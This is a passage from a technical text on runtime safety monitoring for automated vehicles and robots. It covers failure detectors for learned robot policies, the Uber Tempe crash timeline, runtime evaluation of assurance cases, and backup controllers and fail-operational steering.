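An earlier monitor avoided the network's confidence altogether and used geometry and physics. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, checked a list of detected objects in two ways. One check divides the surroundings into square cells and looks for laser reflections where the list has no object, or for objects without reflections. The other predicts each object's next position from its speed and raises an alarm if the motion is physically implausible, for instance if it implies an acceleration above 7 m/s². The team injected errors into the correct object list from a driving simulator:

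| Injected error | Smallest size reliably detected |
|---|---|
| Lasting position error, 0.2 m cells | 0.4 m |
| Lasting position error, 0.5 m cells | 0.7 m |
| Brief speed error | 2 m/s |
| Lasting speed error | 6 m/s |

The team estimates that position errors of about 1 m and speed errors of about 3 m/s are typically dangerous. The monitor therefore misses some dangerous speed errors when they stay constant, because a constant error implies no sudden acceleration and shows up only as a slow mismatch between predicted and measured positions. With real lidar data, the monitor caught about 90% of large position errors and missed the rest because other objects blocked the laser.

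Detection takes up to two time steps of 0.05 to 0.1 s, and each check adds 5 to 18 ms of computing, which would fit the delivery vehicle's time budget. False alarms are more of a problem. The team describes a false-alarm rate below 5 in 1,000 for the motion check as negligible. If that rate applies to each check of each object, a monitor at the limit would raise a false alarm every 10 s on average while tracking a single pedestrian at 20 checks a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would increase the average interval to about 110 hours and add 0.1 s of delay, but the longer interval holds only if the errors are independent.

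### Monitoring learned robot policies

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the arm's movements. Such a robot can fail even when no part is broken, for example by closing its gripper beside a cup and continuing with the task. Setting an alarm threshold for these failures involves the same tradeoff between delay and false alarms, but the signals are much weaker.

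Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, compared several monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. Their own monitor, the progress probe, estimates from the network's internal activity how much of the task remains. It raises an alarm when the estimate falls too far behind the usual schedule. SAFE, a 2025 method, learns from examples of failed runs as well as successful ones. Robometer is a separate model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video. The researchers compared detection at a false-alarm rate of 5% of successful runs:

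| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average first alarm, as share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, simple network | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | 34% | 72% | 56% |

The version of SAFE that catches the most failures is also the slowest to raise the alarm, and it still misses almost a quarter of them. The 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a safety function. If each run lasted a minute, there would be a false alarm every 20 minutes of successful work, 3,000 times as often as one per 1,000 hours. Many of the failures are harmless, such as a misplaced knife, so an operator may be content to have the robot pause and try again. But none of the five detectors would be acceptable as the only protection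 for a person near the arm.

Computing time also differs. The progress probe takes 0.026 ms per estimate on a workstation graphics card, because the network has already done most of the computation. Robometer takes 550 ms, more than half of the delivery vehicle's 0.97 s, to produce an estimate that can then be compared with a threshold.

On a real robot arm, the probe worked well for some tasks but not for pouring coffee beans. In that task, it scored failing moments as less suspicious than successful ones more often than not, so no alarm threshold could separate them reliably. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the network's activity much.

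The share of the run before the first alarm is also a poor measure of delay, because a robot may not go wrong until late in the run. *ReAP* (2026) measures alarms from the moment the failure begins, although a language model supplied those moments and they are only approximate. With one of the two robot policies tested, monitors that warned earlier than *ReAP*'s own gave many more false alarms, and monitors with slightly better overall accuracy than *ReAP*'s raised the alarm, on average, after the failure had begun. These averages include only the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor can appear fast while missing many.

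Smoothing a detector's score also reduces false alarms but delays detection. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine two detectors. One measures how far the network's internal features lie from those in its training data, and needs no smoothing. The other compares each new movement plan with the unexecuted part of the previous one. Because a healthy robot sometimes changes its plan, only persistent disagreement is suspicious, and the researchers found they had to smooth this score heavily, with each new value contributing 10% and the old average 90%. After a sudden jump, the smoothed score takes 7 planning steps to cover half the distance to its new level and 22 to cover nine-tenths.

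The combined monitor raises an alarm if either detector does. In tests on real arms, the plan comparison was better at one task and the feature distance at another:

| Task | Plan comparison | Feature distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The scores summarise how well each monitor catches failures without raising false alarms, and the best possible score is 1. They come from one of the two robot policies in the study. Combining the detectors lowers performance somewhat on the blocks but makes results steadier across tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that combining detectors this way may raise the risk of false alarms. If two detectors each give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the combination can give them in 5% to 10% of those runs. A designer should set the thresholds for the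 combination as a whole.

Researchers usually choose a threshold from a set of calibration runs, so that false alarms stay below a target with high probability. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, object that this doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the target. They test candidate thresholds and accept only those that meet two requirements with a chosen confidence: at most a set share of successful runs trigger false alarms, and at least a set share of failures are detected before they happen.

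In the experiments, both targets held in every trial for which the method certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% of trials for earlier methods. On tasks absent from the calibration runs, the false-alarm target held in only 40–86% of certified trials, compared with 0–21% for earlier methods. The guarantee does not extend to these tasks because it depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. That assumption belongs in the assurance case and needs its own monitor.

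### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software included a deliberate one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

| Time before impact | Event |
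|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detects an "unknown object". The software treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object again, now partly in the vehicle's lane. The software plans to steer around it |
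| 1.2 s | Bicycle again, fully in the vehicle's path. The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The human operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph (17 m/s) |

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told investigators that it feared false detections would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The software therefore spent one second checking the hazard and looking for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the vehicle would brake up to its limit. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, but would not brake hard to soften the impact.

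Suppression made the crash worse, but most of the delay came earlier, during the 4.4 s in which the software failed to recognise that the woman was crossing the road. Every time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement. This resembles a cumulative sum that resets to zero whenever the label changes, however strong the evidence so far. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

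A rough calculation from the recorded speeds separates the effect of suppression from that of recognising the emergency late. When suppression began, the vehicle was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19 m/s. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², with 0.2 s for the brakes to respond, would have cut the impact speed from 17 to about 11 m/s. To stop in time, the vehicle would have had to start braking about 1.7 s before impact, half a second before it recognised the emergency. Both estimates assume that the software lifted its limit on how quickly braking could increase.

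The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are to be expected. But it criticised Uber for combining this suppression with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, which removed a layer of protection. A driverless delivery vehicle has no operator to intervene while the system delays its response, so any confirmation time has to fit within the deadline.

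The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

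After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in steps, watching for side effects, and then removed it. It also kept an object's movement history when the classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before. Stopping from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance, so the software could wait until objects were much closer. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the old speed.

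## Evaluating the argument while the system runs

When the delivery vehicle's monitor counts a third identical reading, it establishes only that claim G3 (the obstacle sensor reads correctly) is currently false for this vehicle. While the vehicle is on the road, a computer has to work out which other claims depend on G3 and what the vehicle may still do, sometimes in a fraction of a second. Some programs carry a true-or-false result up the argument. Others attach a number to each claim or hazard and adjust it as evidence comes in. Engineers can also work through the argument before deployment, so that the vehicle has only a short list of conditions to check.

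### True-or-false results

The simplest program treats each claim in the argument as either true or false. G1 (the vehicle detects any obstacle in time to brake) depends on both G2 (the sensor's range) and G3. When the monitor reports that G3 is false, the program follows the link up to G1, which needs both claims, and marks it as unsupported. G1 is not necessarily false, since the camera might still detect the next obstacle, but the vehicle can't rely on an unsupported claim. If a radar were an acceptable substitute for the sensor, the engineer would have to record that either one is enough. Otherwise, the program would require both.

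Contexts need to be handled separately from goals. At nightfall, G2 and G3 may both still be true, but C1 limits the argument to city roads by day, so the argument no longer covers the trip.

The status of the top claim, G1, is too coarse to determine how the vehicle should respond. A frozen sensor and a dirty window both leave G1 unsupported, but the frozen sensor calls for full braking, while the dirty window calls for a slow drive back to the depot. The vehicle therefore has to choose its response based on which bottom-level claim failed. The marks on higher-level claims are mainly useful for finding other functions that relied on the failed claim.

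*CUBICS* (2026), which estimates the performance of learned components, criticizes such monitors for typically reporting only whether a constraint is violated, without a measure of confidence. It adds that the vehicle's current conditions may be uncertain, such as whether it is raining.

### The ACCESS underwater vehicle

In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) claim that evaluating the assurance case while the system runs could shorten both detection and reaction times. They set out a seven-step method for building a system around its assurance case. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond, where it must not hit anything or splash the workers. A program called the last response engine sits between the operator and the autopilot. When a fixed obstacle is close, the program must switch to a high-caution mode and cut the vehicle's speed to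 0.1 m/s. It can do this only if the obstacle sensors work, so the argument for this behaviour depends on a claim about the sensors.

Wei and colleagues support the sensor claim with two kinds of evidence, one of which is a conventional failure analysis in a spreadsheet. The components listed for the sensor's power supply have a total safety-related failure rate of 129 FIT, of which 8.5 FIT can lead directly to a hazard. The single-point fault metric is therefore 1 − 8.5/129 = 93%, and a short script confirms that it exceeds the 90% target.

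The other is a rule that the system applies to live obstacle readings:

| Value in the reading | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle, north–south and east–west | −50 to 50 |
| Depth of the obstacle | −10 to 0 |
| Speed of the obstacle, north–south and east–west | −5 to 5 |
| Rate of climb of the obstacle | −5 to 5 |

The units are presumably metres and metres per second. A small program copies each reading into a data model, and every 50 ms the runtime tool applies the rule to that model. If a value is out of range, the evidence fails. The sensor claim then loses its support, followed by the claim about slowing down near obstacles and finally the safety claim for the whole vehicle. The tool never takes control of the vehicle, which has to look up the result and select a response, such as stopping. The readings came from a simulation because the vehicle was not yet ready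 for operational trials.

Wei and colleagues write that detecting random hardware faults actively, instead of only calculating their rate, "may result in a shorter" detection time. They also expect a shorter reaction time, because the vehicle can consult the tool and go to a safe state as soon as the assurance case becomes invalid. They measured neither time, and they did not compare the tool with the same range check running on its own.

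The researchers did measure engineering effort. Three engineers applied the method to the same power supply unit. One wrote text documents, which took 505 minutes and produced a case that no computer could evaluate live. Another took 262 minutes with general modelling tools, and the third took 87 minutes with the researchers' own tool. Of those totals, converting the case and setting up live evaluation took 77 minutes with the general tools and 4 minutes with the researchers' tool. Because only one engineer used each approach, some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves, but the 77 minutes give a rough idea of how long conversion and setup take for a power supply without special tools.

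The range rule has a serious gap because it would pass a sensor that never sends any data. Before any data arrive, the model holds a default reading in which every value is zero and the timestamp is −1. The zeros are all within the accepted ranges, and the rule ignores the timestamp. As a real reading, those zeros would describe a motionless obstacle at the water surface, directly above the vehicle. A sensor that goes silent later would also pass if its last good reading stayed in the model. The delivery vehicle's frozen sensor would pass however often the tool ran. The rule also checks only the first obstacle reading in the model, so it would miss a bad second reading.

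A check on the timestamp would catch the silent sensor. The frozen one needs the comparison with previous readings or with wheel speed.

### How long an evaluation takes

Wei and colleagues timed their tool on collections of models of different sizes. The elements they counted include the design models and spreadsheets that the argument refers to as well as the argument itself. If a computer runs evaluations back to back, a fault that just misses one evaluation has to wait for the next to finish, so detection takes up to twice the evaluation time:

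| Model elements | One evaluation | Worst-case detection | Distance covered at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| 269 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 6 m |
| 1,369 | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 24 m |
| 5,689 | 4.1 s | 8.2 s | 123 m |

The delivery vehicle has 0.97 s to detect a fault and decide how to respond, so evaluating an argument with 1,369 elements already takes too long. The largest collection in the researchers' own projects has 5,689 elements, so models of this size occur in practice.

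The real limit is even lower because sampling, confirming the freeze and sending the brake command take 0.34 s of the 0.97 s. That leaves 0.63 s for two evaluations, or about 0.31 s each. Interpolating between the measured times gives a limit of roughly 480 elements. On the wet road, where the vehicle has 0.59 s in total, the limit is about 150 elements.

Even the smallest collection took 0.1 s, twice the 50 ms between evaluations in the underwater example, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. The runtime tool may apply only the rules that depend on live data, while the timings cover all the rules. That would be sensible, since a spreadsheet of failure rates does not need rechecking every 50 ms. But the paper does not state this or report how long the live rules take.

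The timings for larger collections do not help predict how long an evaluation will take. The researchers duplicated their models to make a set of 5,689,000 elements, a thousand times as many as before, and report a time of 48.3 s, only twelve times as long. The next set, a hundred times larger, did not fit in memory because the tool has to load a whole model before querying it. A designer should therefore time the actual argument on the vehicle's own computer, and record the longest time as well as the average.

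### Degrees of confidence

A true-or-false result suits a frozen sensor better than it suits a perception program that misses something now and then. Herd and Heinemann, whose monitor watches a traffic cone detector, give each claim an "opinion" instead. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. The notation is called subjective logic. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the parts are:

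- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. This distinguishes an untested claim from one with mixed results, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could describe either.

The monitor counts violations (images in which the detector misses at least half the cones) over windows of ten images. With one violation in a window, *r* is 9 and *s* is 1. Belief is 9/12 = 0.75, disbelief is 1/12 = 0.08 and uncertainty is 2/12 = 0.17.

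The program then combines this window with the existing opinion about the detector. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. Adding the new counts alone would hardly change that figure, so the program then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window. The researchers deliberately depart from standard probability theory here so that a violation has an immediate effect.

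The size of that effect is easy to estimate if the penalty is exactly proportional and the program starts from the test result alone. (The researchers added some uncertainty to it, to allow for doubts about the test data.) One violation in a window then has these effects:

| | Belief |
|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.956 |
| After adding the counts | 0.956 |
| After the penalty | 0.876 |

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose writing a minimum confidence into each claim, for example 0.95, and reopening the claim for review when confidence falls below that minimum. With the penalty, a single bad image would reopen the claim, whereas without it the claim would reopen only after the detector had failed in one image out of ten for 29 windows in a row.

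Because belief is this sensitive, it no longer estimates how well the detector works. Under the same assumptions, it needs about 440 perfect windows to recover from one bad image, and it falls to about 0.4 after ten windows in which only one image in ten fails. An operator can use belief as an alarm level but should not read it as the probability that the claim is true.

The method is also too slow for the freeze. At an assumed 10 images a second, a window takes 1 s to fill, which exceeds the delivery vehicle's 0.97 s even before any computation. Overlapping windows would give results sooner, but the method assumes windows are separate and independent. Herd and Heinemann also suggest acting on a drop in confidence only after it has lasted for some time, so that the system does not switch back and forth. They have slower decisions in mind, such as adding human oversight, excluding a scenario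 or retraining the detector.

On a real road, the monitor would not have the simulator's record of the cones. It would need a substitute, such as another sensor, and any errors in that substitute would be counted as evidence in the opinion.

Two details of the counting could also inflate confidence. The monitor counts an image with no cones as a success, so ten images of an empty road give a belief of 0.83 in the indicator without testing the detector. The program should skip such images, which would leave uncertainty high. The threshold is also lenient. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never cause a violation, so belief in its performance would keep rising even though it had become much worse than in the tests.

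### Estimates of collision risk

An operator may care more about how likely a crash has become than about belief in a claim. *ReSonAte*, by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, calculates that likelihood from a bow-tie diagram, the kind of diagram the engineers of NASA's Troupe rovers used. The method multiplies how often a threat occurs by the probability that each barrier fails to stop it. Those probabilities change with the weather, component faults and the output of runtime monitors.

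In the simulated city, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. A neural network that steers from camera images is the first barrier. The second is radar-based emergency braking, which never succeeds if the radar fails. In simulation runs, the emergency braking succeeded about 83% of the time in dry weather or light rain and about 5% in heavy rain.

Suppose threats appear once a minute and the neural network handles 70% of them (both figures are invented). In dry weather, the collision rate is 1 × 0.30 × 0.17 = 0.05 a minute. In heavy rain it is 1 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.29 a minute, almost six times as high, even though no part has failed. The assurance case contains a claim that the remaining risk is tolerable. The program converts the estimate into a true-or-false result by marking that claim as invalid when the estimate exceeds a set threshold, and the car can then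 stop.

Hartsell and colleagues compared estimates with outcomes in 608 simulated runs. Averages for six scenes, with 20 runs each and conditions that generally get worse down the table, were:

| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates rank the scenes almost correctly. Across all runs, they also fit the collisions better than a constant rate does, even though the researchers calculated that constant from the same collisions. The estimates tend to be too high above one collision a minute, but they were too low in the two mildest scenes, which is the more dangerous error.

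But the simulated car crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, far too often for a real delivery vehicle, and nobody knows whether the estimates would be as good at one collision in a million hours. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that crashes in a finished product would come from rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom produces. The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently and that the program has exact information about the weather.

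The risk calculation itself takes only 0.3 ms. The monitors that feed it are far more expensive:

| Running on the car's computer | Time per cycle |
|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.024 s |
| With runtime monitors | 0.217 s |
| With monitors and risk calculation | 0.218 s |

Most of the increase comes from a second neural network that checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. The researchers measured these times on a desktop computer with 16 processor cores and four graphics cards. If the cycles ran back to back, the monitor would detect a change within 0.44 s, which would meet the delivery vehicle's deadline. However, the researchers also smooth the estimate over a window of 20. If that means 20 cycles, the estimate takes more than 4 s to fully reflect a sudden change.

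A risk estimate can also show whether a response has helped. In a separate simulation of an underwater vehicle, one thruster lost power and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the control program redistributed the work among the other thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. A claim that could only be true or false would have shown this improvement only if the risk had fallen back below the threshold.

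### Conditional safety certificates

Engineers can avoid most on-board computation by doing the reasoning in advance. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and a computer controls the speed of the one behind. The safe gap depends on both trucks' speeds, the follower's reaction time and how hard each truck can brake.

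The two trucks may come from different manufacturers and meet for the first time on the motorway, so no one can finish the safety argument for the pair beforehand. Rushby made the general point in 2008 that when engineers settle a system's final configuration only at run time, part of its certification has to happen then too. Reich and colleagues address this by giving each truck a conditional safety certificate. It lists what the truck can guarantee, what each guarantee requires from the partner truck, and which conditions the truck's monitors have to confirm.

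In the example, the leader measures its speed in two ways, from the wheels and from the engine. For either gap, the follower also needs a communication delay below 300 ms and a healthy measurement of its own speed.

| Leader's speed measurements | Leader guarantees its speed to within | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and engine both healthy | 2 km/h | Small gap |
| Only engine healthy | 4 km/h | Medium gap |
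| Engine measurement lost | No guarantee | The trucks stop driving as a pair |

The formula for the safe gap gives the extra distance needed in the middle row. The follower has to assume that the leader is driving as slowly as the error allows, because a slower truck stops in a shorter distance. At 80 km/h and with the leader braking at up to 9.81 m/s², an error of 2 km/h adds 1.2 m to the gap and an error of 4 km/h adds 2.5 m. Losing the wheel measurement therefore lengthens the gap by 1.2 m and slightly increases fuel use. If engineers had designed only for the worst case, the trucks would have to keep the longer gap all the time. The main gain here is better performance at the same level of safety, rather than faster fault detection.

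At run time, each truck only has to evaluate a few "and" conditions. Reich and colleagues report no timings, but any processor can do this in far less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from deciding whether a condition holds. Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time*, part of the documentation for software that generates such monitors, describes a filter that takes a majority vote over a window of recent results before computing the guarantees. With ten results a second and a window of five, a lasting fault changes the majority at the third bad result, after at most 0.3 s. If the follower also filtered the guarantees it received from the leader, the worst case would double to 0.6 s, so a designer has to add up the filter delays along the whole chain.

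Missing evidence is less dangerous in this design because a certificate gives a guarantee only while a monitor confirms its conditions. If a sensor has never reported anything, the certificate gives no guarantee that depends on it. The certificate could still give a guarantee based on a frozen sensor if the monitor checked only whether the readings were in range.

The drawback is that the vehicle can use only the combinations that engineers wrote down. In the example, a leader with a healthy wheel measurement but no engine measurement cannot offer any guarantee, although another manufacturer might have found a safe rule for that case. Reich and colleagues also point out that a monitor has to meet the integrity requirements set for the hazard it guards against, which is ASIL D for the trucks. A few logical conditions are much easier to develop and check to that standard than a general modelling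 tool that loads thousands of elements into memory.

### Searching for a new configuration

Sometimes there are too many combinations to list in advance, but there is still time to calculate while the system runs. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) built a controller for an underwater survey vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 m it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. When a sensor slows down or fails, the controller uses a probabilistic model to evaluate combinations of sensors and speed. It selects the combination that minimizes a cost function while meeting both requirements, and adds the results to the assurance case as evidence.

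In one simulated case, a slow sensor would have limited a vehicle with a fixed configuration to 13 measurements per 10 m. The controller switched to another sensor and met the requirement again. Checking each configuration took under 10 ms and checking all of them took less than 1.5 s, but the total time grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

The vehicle is safe during the search because its speed drops to zero if the controller finds no valid configuration within 2 s. At the 3.2 m/s it reached in the tests, the vehicle covers 6.4 m in those 2 s, and the worst result is a short stretch of poor measurements. The delivery vehicle would cover 30 m in the same time and could hit something, so it would have to slow down before searching.

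Calinescu and colleagues also cite earlier work that stored recent results and checked likely configurations before they were needed. This often cut the average time to choose a configuration by a factor of more than ten. These techniques don't help in the worst case, when nobody anticipated the change, so the 2 s limit would still be necessary.

### What to compute in advance

In most cases, whether the vehicle can evaluate the whole argument on board depends on the deadline. Two evaluations plus the other steps must fit within it, even at their slowest. For the frozen sensor, only a small argument would fit. There is little point in evaluating even that, because freezing the vehicle's only distance sensor always leaves G1 without support, and the vehicle has to brake. The designer can work that out once and put the rule next to the sensor.

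The delivery vehicle's list has eight checks, each of which either raises an alarm or does not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. An office computer can evaluate an argument of 1,369 elements in 0.8 s, so it can run through all the combinations in under four minutes. Engineers then review the results, assign a response to each combination, and store a table that the vehicle can search almost instantly.

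With 30 checks, there would be about a billion combinations, which would take 27 years to compute. But the designer could restrict the table to the normal state, every single alarm and every pair of alarms. These 466 cases would take about six minutes. For any other combination, the vehicle would use a cautious default, which is appropriate because three simultaneous alarms usually mean that something fundamental has failed, such as the power supply.

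Working through the table can also reveal dependencies that a designer would miss when looking at one monitor at a time. For example, the check on the obstacle sensor's accuracy compares distance readings with wheel speed. If the wheel-speed sensor fails, the obstacle sensor may still be fine, but the vehicle has lost its evidence for part of G3. A true-or-false evaluation would find this dependency, provided that somebody had included it in the argument.

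Evaluating the whole argument makes more sense when the argument has changed or when the answer can wait. A software update, a new type of camera or an overdue calibration can affect claims in many parts of the argument, and the vehicle can stay parked while a computer checks them. A full evaluation can also help an operator decide whether the vehicle may continue at a lower speed after an emergency stop. Confidence scores and risk estimates also suit this slower evaluation, because they need many observations and support decisions such as lowering a speed limit in the rain.

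If the vehicle also evaluates the whole assurance argument while driving, the result may arrive after the freeze monitor has stopped the vehicle. The program that evaluates the argument may add restrictions but must not cancel the braking, because its data could be several seconds old.

The stored table must also match the argument. If engineers withdraw a test report after an update, a table computed from the old case may still allow full speed. At start-up, the vehicle should compare the version numbers of the table, the argument and its own software, and stay parked if they do not match.

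## Choosing a safe state and reaching it in time

The delivery vehicle's stored table matches each failed claim with a response, but the vehicle has to carry out that response with whatever still works. A response that relies on the failed part may do more harm than the fault. Full braking takes 3 s and needs little more than brakes, while pulling over takes much longer and needs steering, a free space and a view of the kerb.

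### Handing control to a simpler program

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex for machines whose main controller is too complicated to verify. A much simpler backup controller runs alongside it. A switch gives the backup control before the main controller can take the machine into a state from which the backup could not recover. Engineers then have to verify only the switch and the backup, because the main controller can make mistakes without causing an accident.

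ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, defines a similar architecture, and He and colleagues based theirs on it. Their system monitors a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The monitor reads the network's outputs and other data, such as pilot input and duplicate sensors. If it detects an important violation, the switch can select a backup, which might be a simple calculation of position from speed and heading, or a mode that stops the aircraft and contacts a remote operator.

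The switch has to act early. Suppose the delivery vehicle's backup does nothing except brake in a straight line. From 15 m/s it needs 22.5 m, so a designer might switch when an obstacle is 22.5 m away. But the main controller stays in command while the monitor notices the problem and the brakes respond, and in the worst case it accelerates during that time. The switch therefore has to act while

*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

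- *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *v* the vehicle's speed.
- *T* is the longest delay between crossing the limit and full braking.
- *a* is the hardest acceleration the main controller can command.
- *b* is the braking of the backup.

With the earlier figures for the monitor's cycle, computation, communication and brake pressure, *T* is 0.30 s. If *a* is 2 m/s², the limit is 28.9 m. A vehicle that switched at 22.5 m would hit the obstacle at 8 m/s.

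The limit grows quickly as the monitor slows. If the program ran once a second, *T* would be 1.25 s and the limit 50.9 m. On a street with a 40 m view, the vehicle could not see that far, so it could not safely leave the main controller in command at that speed.

A limit with a large margin can also interfere with normal driving. If a planner brakes evenly from 40 m away to stop right at a stopped car's bumper, the vehicle has 4.4 m left when it has slowed to 5 m/s. The limit at that speed is 4.7 m, so the backup would activate at the end of every such stop. Aiming to stop 2 m short avoids this.

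The formula works only if *d* is correct. If the sensor froze at 60 m, the formula would still be satisfied until the collision, so the switch must also act when claim G3 (the obstacle sensor reads correctly) fails.

For many machines, the limit depends on more than one distance. He and colleagues simulated taxiing from different starting positions and headings. Almost no runs succeeded when the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centre line, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. At 40 feet, runs that started left of the line tended to succeed much more often than those that started right of it. These runs tested the neural network, but a designer could use the same method to find the positions and headings from which a backup can recover.

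### The choices for a vehicle

A road vehicle has a handful of possible responses. For the delivery vehicle at 15 m/s, plausible figures are:

| Response | Time to standstill | Distance | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard (5 m/s²) | 3 s | 22.5 m | Brakes, and steering on a bend |
| Stop gently in the lane (2.5 m/s²) | 6 s | 45 m | The same, and a clear road for 45 m |
| Slow to 8 m/s, pull over after 100 m | 20 s | 156 m | Forward and side view, steering, a free space |
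| Continue at 8 m/s to a depot 3 km away | 6 minutes | 3 km | Everything needed to drive at 8 m/s |

The vehicle can also ask a human operator for help, but an operator who takes 10 s to answer can't help with an obstacle 40 m ahead, because a vehicle moving at 15 m/s covers 150 m in that time. The vehicle needs another safe response to carry out while it waits.

The choice of safe state depends on the fault and on where the vehicle is. The British Standards Institution's definition, *Minimal risk condition*, gives two examples. A vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar might have to stop immediately.

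A vehicle that continues on a backup is exposed to a second failure for only a short time. If the backup has a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 FIT, the chance that it fails during a six-minute drive to the depot is one in ten million. This figure assumes that the first fault did not also weaken the backup, so it would not be valid if the primary and backup shared a power supply.

### Why steering needs a backup that keeps working

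A vehicle coasts and slows if its electric drive motor shuts down, but if its steering shuts down on a bend, it usually leaves its lane before it can stop. JTEKT calculated that a car travelling at 50 km/h on a curve of 88 m radius would leave its lane 0.74 s after losing steering. Stopping from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 2.8 s. The steering therefore has to keep working after a fault, a property engineers call fail-operational.

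*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes a BMW driving system that was then in road tests. The system has two channels that can each drive the car, with separate sensors, computing, brakes and power steering. Only the main channel has a drive unit, because it is safe for the drive unit to stop producing output.

Each control unit runs a small program with four states: starting up, ready, active and passive. The main channel is normally active and the backup is ready. When a unit detects its own fault, it goes passive, and the others shut down the failed channel and activate the backup. They do the same if they stop receiving messages from a unit. The backup computer can also control the main brakes and steering if these still work, since they have more functions than the backup ones.

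The safety requirements allow 200 ms for the switch, just within the 240 ms available on JTEKT's curve. The car must then slow down, which limits the risk, so Schmid and colleagues accept ASIL B for driving on the backup, compared with ASIL D for normal driving.

They checked the switching logic with a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a rule. It found faults that they believe other analyses would have overlooked. To keep the search manageable, they included only the combinations of failures that ISO 26262 requires. The design still depends on detection. An undetected fault in normal operation, or a second fault on the backup, leads directly to loss of control. If a steering computer kept sending an old but plausible angle, for example, there would be no silence for the other units to detect.

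Steer-by-wire cars have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so the driver can't steer mechanically if the motor fails. In *A Fail-Operational Assessment for Controllability and Comfortability of Steer-by-Wire Systems*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2021) assessed the switch to a backup with questionnaires, vehicle measurements and physiological data. They used controllability to set the fault tolerant time, and for automated driving they also considered passengers' comfort.

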